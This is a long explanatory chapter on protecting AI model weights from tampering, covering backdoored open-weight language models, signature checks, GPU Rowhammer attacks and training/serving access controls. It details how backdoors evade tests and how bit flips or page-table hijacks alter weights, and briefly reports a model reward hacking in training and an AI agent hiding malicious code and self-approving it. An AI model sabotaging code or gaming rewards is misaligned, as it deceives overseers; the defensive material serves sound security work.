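To find out how the backdoor works, Fogel and colleagues built a small model with 14.2 million weights and a similar memory. In this model, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen output 96.6% of the time. When the researchers forced the gates shut over the trigger, the rate fell to 0.32%, so the backdoor depended on the memory. The attack worked 95.1% of the time with the original gates and the altered conversion, but only 8.9% of the time with the altered gates and the original conversion. Most of the harmful change was therefore in what the memory added rather than in the gates. The researchers did not repeat these tests on the large model.

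*BadEngram* is also an experiment, and its threat model assumes that the victim accepts the altered file.

### Why behavioural tests can miss a backdoor

A tester who compared the two versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without using the trigger would have had no reason to suspect the altered one, which gave slightly fewer harmful answers on HarmBench than the original. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered copy trained on AdvBench scored 84% and the original 87%, a difference small enough to be chance.

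A tester is very unlikely to find the trigger by trial and error. Even a tester who knew that it consisted of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits would have 26³ × 10⁴, or about 176 million, possibilities to try. A million different guesses would have a 0.6% chance of including the right one. The tester would also have to combine each guess with a harmful request, and the altered model often refused such requests even when the trigger was correct.

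Some triggers are a type of content or a context rather than a fixed string. The drug company's assistant responded to confidential research data in general, which could take many forms. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment that planted the same backdoor in five models, with a trigger that depends on the context of the code. Such triggers are harder to train, but searching the model's inputs for a suspicious phrase will not find them.

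Specialised scanners have had mixed results. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports on BadBone, an attack that plants a backdoor in image-recognition models. The backdoor stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task by a particular method. Before that, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as on a clean model, and afterwards close to 99% of the time. Two of the six published defences the researchers tried, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models clean. Another suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to rely on. The figures may not carry over to language models, but the attack shows that a model can pass a scan on download and still misbehave after the customer adapts it.

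Microsoft built a scanner that looks for traces of backdoor training in language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and extracts suspicious phrases. It then tests whether each phrase draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output less random. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. A trigger based on a topic would probably be harder to detect, since no single phrase activates the backdoor.

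### Checking a file with hashes and a signature

Changing even one weight changes a file's hash, so a comparison with the publisher's originals would expose the altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The comparison would not expose the drug company's adapter, because the base model's files are unchanged and the adapter has no clean original. The check takes some work by the publisher and some by the company that downloads the model:

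1. The publisher computes a hash of every shard, usually with a standard method called SHA-256. It does the same for the settings files and anything else that affects the model's behaviour.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a short file called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds.
4. The company obtains the matching public key from a source it trusts and uses it to check the signature on the manifest.
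5. It computes the hash of every file it has downloaded and compares the results with the manifest. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or not on the list, it rejects the model.
6. The server loads exactly those files, and nobody else can write to them between the check and the load.

If an attacker alters one shard of the weights, its hash no longer matches the manifest. The attacker can put the new hash in the manifest, but then the manifest no longer matches its signature, and making a new signature requires the publisher's private key.

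In Hadad's attack, the customer uploaded a good file, but the service read a bad one seconds later, so checking the model before the upload would not have helped. The serving side has to check the file and repeat the check whenever a server restarts.

The manifest must also cover the whole model. Fogel and colleagues built a verifier that compares Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's files with a signed manifest before loading them. It accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. A check of the memory table alone would have passed the altered copy, because none of the table's entries had changed.

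### When the hash comes from the same page as the file

Many download pages show a hash beside each file. A company can compare it with the hash of its downloaded copy to detect a damaged or incomplete download, but this check offers little protection against someone who has taken over the publisher's account. That person can upload an altered weight file along with its new hash, and the company would accept the file because the hashes match.

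The same thing can happen with a signature if the public key comes from the compromised page. The attacker makes a new key pair, signs the altered model with the private key and puts the public key on the page. The check then proves only that the same person supplied the file and the key.

The company therefore needs something that the attacker cannot change along with the file, such as the publisher's public key from an earlier release or a hash that the company recorded when it first approved the model. With that hash, the company could detect a later swap even if the publisher never signed anything, but it could not tell whether the file had already been altered before the first download.

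The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool follows the steps above and stores the manifest and signature in one file that travels with the model. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that lets them sign with an existing login. Sigstore ties a short-lived key to the identity behind that login and records the signature in a public log. With Sigstore, the publisher doesn't have to protect a private key for years and can search the log for signatures it did not make. A company downloading the model must still know which identity to expect, because an attacker can get a valid Sigstore signature under another name.

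NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but signing does not appear to be common elsewhere. Help Net Security notes in *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Red Hat, which sells signing tools, overstated the problem when it wrote in September 2026 that nobody signs safetensors files.

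### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed file can still be harmful, because a signature only identifies who approved it. If the maker of the drug company's adapter had signed it, every check would have passed. The checks would also pass if a publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data and signed the result, or if an intruder altered the weights before the publisher signed them. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

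Signing keys can also leak, and anyone who obtains one can sign altered weights in the publisher's name. Signatures on old versions remain valid, so an attacker could replace a corrected model with an earlier, faulty one that the publisher signed. To prevent this, the company has to record which version it approved as well as whose signature it accepts.

In guidance on open-weight models published in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" and use signatures to confirm that a file matches what the publisher released, Help Net Security reports. They explain, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

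This order makes sense because test results apply only to the file that was tested, and without the signature check the company's server might load a different one. Testing is still necessary afterwards. Microsoft and NVIDIA note that merging, compressing or fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards while leaving its performance intact. They also recommend controls that an organisation can update quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, because replacing a model's weights takes longer.

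### What lineage tools can establish

When a model has no signature, its weights still hold evidence of where it came from. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool, estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architectures, and if the designs match exactly, it classes the models as related. If that comparison is inconclusive, it examines the weights. Help Net Security describes five measures that the kit combines into a score from 0 to 1:

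- how the numbers that represent different tokens relate to each other;
- how large those numbers are, which partly reflects how often words occurred in training;
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes;
- how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- how closely the weights in corresponding layers match.

The last measure is close to zero for models that different teams trained independently, even if they used the same design.

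Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. With a threshold of 0.70, it classified 107 correctly. The published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. The kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models, a small selection from a site that hosts more than 2 million.

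This can expose a false claim to have trained a model from scratch, or show that a model descends from one with a known flaw or a restrictive licence. The method requires the model's weights. Cursor serves Composer 2 without publishing its weights, so outsiders could not have used this method to discover that it came from Kimi K2.5.

The kit should identify ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which it is, but the kit is not designed to detect tampering. To check whether the file is the version Alibaba published, the company would have to compare the file's hash with one from a source the attacker could not have changed.

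## Changing weights in memory by flipping bits

Even after a server checks a weight file against its publisher's hash and loads it, the weights in the accelerator's memory can change. Memory chips store bits as electric charge. A program that reads some locations often enough can disturb the charge in nearby ones and flip their bits, a technique called Rowhammer. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014 and first made it work on a discrete graphics card in 2025.

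Suppose the company with the HR assistant runs its 14 GB model on a rented NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and the cloud provider lets several customers take turns on the card. Another customer could then flip bits in the company's weights without having permission to write to them.

### How Rowhammer works

A memory chip holds its cells in rows. To read anything in a row, the memory controller has to activate the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. Cells also lose charge by themselves, so the memory regularly refreshes every row by reading it and writing the same values back. If a program activates a row enough times between two refreshes, the charge in a nearby cell can change so much that the memory reads it as the opposite bit. The refresh then writes the wrong value back, and it stays there until a program overwrites it.

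The attacker therefore has to flip the bit before the row is refreshed. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured the timing on an RTX A6000, which refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds. A row needs at least 12,300 activations in that time to flip a bit nearby. The memory also has a defence that tracks up to 16 busy rows per bank and refreshes their neighbours early. The researchers overwhelmed it by hammering 24 rows at once, most of them decoys. By running many threads in parallel, they reached about 393,000 activations per refresh period, or 16,400 for each row, which is enough to flip a bit.

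The GPU's access controls do not stop a Rowhammer attack because they check whether the address in a write request belongs to the program making it. The attacking program only reads its own memory, so all its requests are legitimate. The reads flip bits in cells that belong to someone else, without any write request to those cells.

The attacker needs the victim's data to be near its own, in the same memory bank. In the *GPUHammer* experiment, two customers took turns using the GPU in slices of 250 milliseconds, and their data stayed in memory between turns. The attacker first searched its own memory for weak cells, then released a block that contained one. The memory manager gave released blocks to the next program that requested memory, so the victim loaded part of its model into that block. The attacker still controlled the surrounding rows and could hammer them.

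### What one flip does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. A standard 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number m. For most numbers, the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, s = 0, e = 14 and m = 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

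| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | Sign, exponent and fraction afterwards | New value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.50049 |
| Seventh fraction bit from the right | 0 01110 0001000000 | 0.53125 |
| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

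In the float16 format, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies almost any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536. Each layer of a model adds up many products of weights and inputs, so a single enormous weight can dominate its sum and pass a wrong result to later layers. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

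### GPUHammer's eight flips

Lin and colleagues found eight weak cells on the RTX A6000 after hammering each of four banks for about 30 hours. They used four of the cells to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of those four lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and the other two with fraction bits.

With the exponent flips, the accuracy of the ResNet50 classifier fell from 80.26% to 0.08% in one case and 0.02% in the other. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. The fraction flips changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results of 50 attempts per model. Each attempt moved the victim's data so that the flip hit a different weight. Fifty attempts took about half an hour, but for one of the exponent cells, eight were enough to destroy nearly all of the models' accuracy on average.

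This does change the weights in GPU memory, but the attacker could only break the model. The HR company would soon notice that its assistant was producing nonsense, and restarting the server would reload the correct weights.

The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it and in July advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair or report a few flips. In the advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA wrote that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" and did not list which cards were safe or unsafe.

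### From one flip to control of the machine

In April 2026, three groups published attacks that flipped bits in page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and the hardware relies on it to keep programs apart. NVIDIA's GPUs store their page tables in the same memory as everything else. The attacks are Hu, Brown and colleagues' *GDDRHammer*, Wan, Guo and colleagues' *GeForge* and Lin, Yan and colleagues' *GPUBreach* (2026). The *GPUBreach* attack works as follows:

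1. The attacker gets the GPU to place part of the attacker's own page table on a weak cell.
2. It hammers nearby rows until a bit flips in an entry, so one of its addresses now leads to a different physical location.
3. It gets the GPU to place another part of its page table at that location.
4. It can now edit its own page table with ordinary writes, and so give itself access to any location in the GPU's memory.

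After that, the attacker can change another customer's weights without flipping any more bits. The attacker can choose which weights to change and what values to give them, so they could install a backdoor rather than just break the model.

Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory, but did not demonstrate such a backdoor. They also altered a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while the library was in GPU memory, which cut image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. This second attack left the weights unchanged, so checking only the weights would not have revealed it.

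All three attacks can also spread from the GPU to its host computer. A page-table entry has a field that determines whether it points to the GPU's memory or the host's, and an attacker who controls the entry can change that field. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, blocks *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*, but Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default. *GPUBreach* works even with the IOMMU on, because it exploits memory errors in NVIDIA's driver to gain root access (full administrator control). An attacker with root access could also alter a checkpoint file on the host, and that change would survive a restart.

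Hu and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards they tested, but on none of the eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte.

Some coverage of the April attacks mentions 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) credits this result to *GeForge*. The 25-card study in *GDDRHammer* included no RTX 3060, so the result cannot have come from that study.

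The *GPUBreach* team reported its attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and then to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid a $600 bounty. All three attacks required ECC to be off, but the team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### How ECC works and how GPUThor defeated it

ECC stores a few check bits with each group of data bits. Only some combinations of data and check bits are valid, and the usual type of code ensures that any two valid combinations differ in at least four places. What the hardware does depends on how many bits flip in one group:

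- **One flip:** The result is one step from the original and at least three from any other valid combination, so the hardware restores the original.
- **Two flips:** The result may be equally close to several valid combinations. The hardware can tell that something is wrong but not which bits to repair, so it reports an error.
- **Three flips:** The result may be only one step from a different valid combination. The hardware then changes a fourth bit, records a successful repair and passes on the wrong data.

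Error-correcting code (ECC) memory can also miss more than three flips in the same group of bits. The early attacks flipped too few bits to hit any group twice, so ECC stopped them.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips in *GPUThor* than earlier attacks had. Those attacks had mostly activated decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target. The researchers found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once every 72 refresh commands, so they could concentrate on the target's neighbours for longer. They also found a way to stop the GPU from merging repeated reads of the same row into one. Together, these changes let them hammer the neighbouring rows up to 6.6 times as hard as *GPUHammer* had.

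With ECC off, four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation had between 72,768 and 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte. Across four banks on each card, a total of 387 groups of 16 bytes had two flips and two groups had three. The RTX A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | ECC | What the researchers achieved |
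| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Broke image classifiers |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Off | Access to host memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 | Off | Root access to the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | Root access to the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Off for the count, on for attacks on the A6000 | Root access to the host |

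The researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The paper shows that they gained root access with ECC on for the A6000 only, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that they did so for all four cards.

On that card, hammering four banks with ECC on produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one three-bit flip that it corrected wrongly. Each of the 94 errors crashed every program on the GPU and forced a reset. The attack caused about one crash an hour, so it can also keep a shared card out of service.

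Both kinds of error can give an attacker control. The triple flip corrupted data without a crash, so it could change a page table in the usual way. After a double flip, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before shutting down, and an attacker who has already prepared the page tables can use the corrupted entry in that time. Of the 94 double-flip errors, 26 fell in suitable places. Finding usable flips took about four days, but the attack took less than two minutes. The double-flip version needs the IOMMU off, while the triple-flip version works with it on.

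ECC still makes it much harder to tamper with weights directly. A 16-byte group holds eight 16-bit weights, and an attacker has to flip at least three bits in the same group to change them undetected. Two flips would crash the server, and the operator would then reload the model. Against ECC, an attacker would do better to flip bits in a page table and then change the weights with ordinary memory writes.

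NVIDIA issued a new notice on August 21, 2026. The notice advises customers to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitor error reports and restrict untrusted programs, according to The Next Web. No software patch exists, and the researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware. They plan to publish their attack code on November 15.

### What the tests found on data-centre memory

The vulnerable cards all use GDDR6 memory, while the largest data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the chips are stacked. No GPU with HBM has shown a flip in these studies. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e, and found no flips. The stronger attack in *GPUThor* also failed on an A30, which uses HBM2, and on several data-centre cards with other memory, including the A10, L4 and L40. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA says tests with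 the same attack patterns found no flips on HBM2e.

Reports about *GPUThor* nevertheless describe the A100 as a card on which the attack could work, based on a prediction in the paper rather than a test. The A100 can confine some memory errors to the program that triggered them, which makes it harder to crash other customers' work. Lin and colleagues did not cause a triple flip on an A100, but they point out that its ECC is no stronger than the A6000's, so an attacker who could cause one might still take control.

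HBM may still be vulnerable to a better attack. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests of HBM2 chips outside a GPU in which flips appeared after about 20,000 activations. HBM2e also has its own error correction inside the chip, which could have repaired single flips on the A100 before the researchers saw them. They expect the same of the H100's newer HBM3. For now, the demonstrated risk is mostly to smaller models on workstation cards, such as the HR company's 14 GB model. Serving a model of 70 billion weights or more usually requires data-centre GPUs.

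### Attacks on language models

Many papers on bit flips only simulate them, changing chosen bits in software and measuring the effect on the model. This shows how fragile the model is, but not whether an attacker could flip those bits in real memory. For example, according to Lin and colleagues, *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) simulated single flips in image classifiers and found that one flip could cut accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. *GPUHammer* later caused the same kind of damage with real flips on a GPU.

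Making a language model misbehave in a chosen way is harder than breaking it, because only certain bits have the intended effect. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) jailbreaks language models with at most 25 targeted bit flips. Lin and colleagues cite it in *GPUBreach* as one of the few attacks already achieved with Rowhammer on GPUs. An attacker needs to know the weights to identify which bits to flip. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the same checkpoint and work out the flips in advance.

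The attacker then needs weak cells in the right places. The memory manager in *GPUHammer* places data in steps of 256 bytes, or 2,048 bits, so each weak cell can flip only the bits at one position out of every 2,048. If weak cells are spread evenly over these positions, there was about a 0.4% chance that any of the eight *GPUHammer* found could flip a particular bit. *GPUThor* found 57,247 weak cells in four banks of the same type of card, and on the same assumption about 28 of them should be able to flip that bit. The true number is lower because most cells flip in only one direction. An attack that needs to flip 25 particular bits needs a suitable weak cell for each one.

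An attacker who controls the page tables can write any values they like, so an edit that researchers have tested only in software becomes possible on a real server. *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* are therefore more serious for language models than one would judge from the number of flips alone, although neither team used this access to change a language model's weights. *GPUThor* ran all its tests on cards that the researchers owned or on rented machines that they controlled.

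### Detecting and undoing a flip

A hash comparison at load time can't detect a bit flipped later. Repeating the check on the file doesn't help, since the file on disk has not changed. The operator has to check the copy in GPU memory, but the publisher's hash may not apply to that copy because the server can rearrange or compress the weights as it loads them. The server would need to compute its own reference value immediately after loading.

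Such a check need not add much to the server's work. The server reads all the weights once to generate one token, and a full check requires at least that much memory traffic, plus computing the hash. Running the check once a minute might be practical, but users could receive answers from altered weights for up to a minute before the server detected the change.

Another approach is to store the weights in a code that makes errors detectable or repairable. The simplest code adds one parity bit to each 16-bit weight, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. This uses 6.25% more memory and detects any single flip in a weight, but it can't detect two flips in the same weight or repair any errors. Codes that can repair errors need more bits or more computation.

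| Defence | What it does | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECC on an RTX A6000 | Repairs single flips and reports double ones | 3% to 10% slower for machine learning, 6.25% of memory |
| One parity bit per 16-bit weight | Detects single flips in a weight | 6.25% more memory, plus the checks |
| Dedicated GPU | Keeps other customers off the card | Rent for the whole card |
| Reload from a verified copy | Removes flips from the weights | Interrupted service while the model loads |

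These software checks are meant to detect accidental or random damage. An attacker who controls the page tables could also alter the checking program or the reference value it uses, so a clean result from a compromised machine is weak evidence that the weights are unchanged.

Renting a whole GPU prevents another customer from hammering the company's weights. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can do the same on some data-centre cards by giving each customer a separate part of the memory. So can its confidential-computing mode, which assigns whole GPUs to one customer. According to Lin and colleagues, both prevent the *GPUHammer* attack because customers' data no longer share a memory bank. A dedicated card is still at risk if the company runs untrusted code on it, such as a script that came with a downloaded model. *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* work from an ordinary program on a machine with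 a single customer.

An operator can also watch for an attack in progress by monitoring the GPU's count of repaired bit flips. Hammering with ECC on usually causes many single flips, which the GPU repairs, before it causes a double or triple flip that is useful to the attacker. A sudden rise in the count is a good reason to suspend other programs on the card and investigate. Lin and colleagues caution that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

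An operator who suspects a flip can restore the weights by reloading the model from a verified copy. At 2 GB per second, the HR company's model would take about seven seconds to load. But the weak cells remain, so the attacker can try again unless the operator removes the attacker's access or moves the model to another card. If the attacker may have gained root access to the host, the operator should rebuild the machine before reloading the model and fetch the checkpoint from storage the attacker could not write to.

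## Access controls that separate serving from training

An operator can undo a change to its model only if it still has a clean checkpoint somewhere the attacker couldn't write to. That depends on permissions set before the attack. A server has to read the weights to answer requests but never has to write a checkpoint, so the operator can give it read-only access.

A model's weights must be online for people to use it, though they would be safer offline. In a post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI pointed out that users can reach a model only through machines that accept requests from the internet, which makes those machines a target. Researchers also need the weights on research machines, which an intruder can enter with a researcher's credentials. Using different accounts, networks and permissions for serving and research can prevent an intruder who breaks into one from gaining control of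 the other.

### Who can do what

Suppose the operator whose API the HR company uses trains its own model of 70 billion weights, or about 140 GB. The table shows one strict way to divide the permissions. Promotion means approving a checkpoint and moving it from the training side to the serving side.

| Who or what | Send prompts | Read weights | Write checkpoints | Promote a checkpoint | Load it |
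| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End user | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| API customer | Yes | No | No, but may order a fine-tuned copy | No | No |
| Serving process | No, only answers them | Approved checkpoints only | No | No | Yes |
| On-call engineer | Yes | With temporary approval | No | No | Can restart servers or return to an earlier approved checkpoint |
| Researcher | Yes | Training side, through research tools | Only by starting a training job | Can request it | No |
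| Training job | Yes, on the training side | Training side only | New files in the training store | No | No |
| Release pipeline | Test prompts | Yes | Copies into the production store | Yes, after two people approve | Starts the rollout |

Under these rules, a researcher or training job that can produce new weights can't publish them. The release pipeline, an automated program that can't train models, publishes them instead.

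Researchers often have broader access than they need. They have to start jobs and measure results, but they seldom have to open the weight files. In its October 2024 security plans, Anthropic proposed research tools that work without direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

The table leaves out the cloud administrator, who can change the permissions. An administrator could give the serving process write access to checkpoints, swap a file and then restore the old setting. Anyone who can edit the release pipeline's code could do something similar. Two people should therefore have to approve changes to the permissions and the pipeline, as well as the promotion of weights. The plans on Anthropic's policy page would partly meet this requirement, because engineers would have to define new production infrastructure in code and the security team would have to review changes to it.

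### Making the serving side read-only

An operator can put training and serving in separate cloud accounts. Each account holds its own machines, storage and permissions, and a credential from one account does not work in another unless an administrator allows it. If a firewall also blocks connections from the training machines to the public servers, an intruder on a training machine can't call a public server's weight-update functions, even if someone left them on by mistake.

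Anthropic is trying out stricter isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity and planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. It had put less work into their physical security.

Each machine also needs a way to prove its role. A password stored in a file works for anyone who copies it, as did the 1,681 live tokens that Lasso found in public code. The cloud service can instead give each server a short-lived machine identity, with a credential that expires after, say, an hour. A copy found in last week's logs no longer works. But an intruder who is still on the server can collect the next credential, so short expiry times help more against leaks than against break-ins.

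Checkpoints belong in write-once storage, where a training job can add a file but can't replace or delete one until a set period has passed. This keeps an intruder from destroying the clean copies. Earlier checkpoints also let a developer undo training that went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, then resumed from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

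Servers usually find the current model through a small record that maps a name to a file. Even if the model files are in write-once storage, an attacker who can edit this record can send every server to a different checkpoint. Only the release pipeline should be able to change the record.

A read-only checkpoint folder doesn't stop an attacker with administrator rights on the server, so the operator should also deny the serving identity write permission in the storage service. That service enforces the restriction on other machines, so the attacker can damage the server's own copy but not the checkpoint that other servers will load.

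Operators can further restrict access by encrypting the checkpoint. A separate key service then releases the decryption key only to servers with the right identity. The service can also require attestation, a report signed by the server's hardware that identifies the software the machine loaded. An intruder who copies the encrypted file from storage can't read the weights without the key.

Encryption alone does not stop someone from altering the file. A common method, counter mode, combines each bit p of the weights with a bit k from a secret stream:

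c = p ⊕ k

The bit c = p ⊕ k is 1 if p and k differ and 0 if they match, so flipping c in the stored file flips p after decryption, whatever k was. An attacker who knew the file's layout could flip the exponent bits of chosen weights without learning the key. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag, computed from the file and the key, so that decryption fails if anyone has changed even one bit.

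The operator also needs a record of who did what, in a form that an intruder can't quietly edit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry eₙ comes with a hash computed from that entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If an intruder deletes the entry for an unauthorised promotion, none of the later hashes match. The intruder could recompute all of them, so the log server should regularly send its latest hash to an account that the intruder can't reach.

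### One checkpoint's way into production

With these controls in place, a new checkpoint reaches the public in the following steps:

1. The training job writes the checkpoint to the training store under a new name.
2. An evaluation job tests the checkpoint and records the results together with the file's hash.
3. A researcher requests promotion of that hash and gives a reason.
4. A second person reviews the results and approves the same hash, using a separate account and a physical security key.
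5. The release pipeline verifies the request and the approval, copies the file into the production store, recomputes the hash and signs the manifest.
6. A few public servers obtain the decryption key, check the signature and load the checkpoint. They receive 1% of requests.
7. If errors and complaints stay at normal levels, the pipeline extends the rollout to 10% of requests, then half, then all.
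8. The previous checkpoint stays in the production store in case the operator needs to go back.

The approval has to specify the hash. If it specified only a file, someone could replace the file between steps 4 and 5, much as Hadad's program replaced a model in the seconds after its upload to Google's service.

Requiring a second person to approve each change means that one stolen account or one careless employee is not enough to make it. Such a rule, if the system had enforced it, would have stopped the xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone. But software can only check that a second account approved the change, and the same person may control both accounts. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to plant malicious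 code in a real open-source project. The agent hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve its own change. A company can make this harder by giving each account its own physical key and checking who holds it.

The approver has to rely on the test results and the record of how the checkpoint was made, so a backdoor introduced during training can pass this review.

A staged rollout catches faults that appear in ordinary use. If a fault affects a fraction q of replies, the chance of seeing no example in n replies is (1 − q)ⁿ. With one bad reply in 10,000 and a first stage of 50,000 replies, that chance is about 0.7% if every reply is checked. If no user types a backdoor's trigger, q is zero and a longer rollout won't reveal the backdoor.

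### What a thief could reach

Someone who steals the HR company's API key can send prompts at the company's expense. Depending on the key's permissions, they may also be able to use the company's files and fine-tuned copies of the model. The key gives no access to the operator's checkpoints or release pipeline.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. They could reach several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. An outside tip alerted Anthropic, which contained the access within 90 minutes. Anthropic says nobody took weights or reached customer data. The contractors could use a powerful model, which is serious in itself, but they had no way to change it.

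An intruder who compromises a public server can read the weights, because the server itself must read them, and can overwrite the copy in the server's memory, but can't change the weights in the production store. If internal services accept any request from inside the network, though, the intruder may be able to use the server to get into other systems.

Limiting a server's outgoing data rate slows the theft of model weights. Copying out 140 GB of weights would take under two minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 39 hours at 1 MB per second, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Text replies are much smaller, so a serving system can work under a fairly low limit.

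A stolen engineer's credential gives the thief that engineer's access. The on-call engineer in the table can restart servers and return to an earlier checkpoint, so a thief could bring back an old version with a known weakness. The thief could also request access to the weights, but a colleague would have to approve it. A thief with a researcher's credential could tamper with training data or evaluation code, but this route is slower, and the resulting checkpoint would still have to get through promotion. If one administrator can change permissions alone, a thief with that administrator's credential could bypass all these controls.

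Thieves can bypass these controls when weights are stored outside the systems they protect. Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on securing AI laboratories against nation states, said in a talk that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. Such copies mainly create a risk of theft.

### Where the separation is hard to keep

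The servers that accept new weights during reinforcement learning can usually stay on the training side. But when the training uses live reactions from users, as Cursor's does, the public servers have to pass data to the training side, and the training side has to pass checkpoints back. The operator can send both through storage. A trainer reads logs from one store and a public server reads approved checkpoints from another, so neither machine has to accept commands from the other.

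Frequent releases make human approval harder. A five-hour cycle like Composer's allows about five promotions a day, and one of 1.5 to 2 hours, like Tab's, allows 12 to 16. If two people spent half an hour each on every checkpoint, 16 promotions would take 16 hours of work a day, and the reviewers would probably stop looking closely. It makes more sense for them to approve the training code, the data sources and the scores needed to pass, and let the pipeline promote checkpoints that meet those conditions. The operator then depends heavily on its automated tests, because an outsider who can influence the data doesn't have to get a checkpoint past a human reviewer. Keeping a fallback checkpoint that people have examined thoroughly would limit the damage if a harmful one passed the tests.

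Emergencies create pressure to skip reviews. When GPT-4o turned sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI needed to act within hours, and waiting for a full review would have prolonged the harm. A sensible exception is to let a single engineer restore a recent approved checkpoint, because this introduces no new weights. A corrected checkpoint would still need two approvals. Some companies also keep an emergency account with wide permissions, which should alert the security team whenever anyone uses it and expire within hours.

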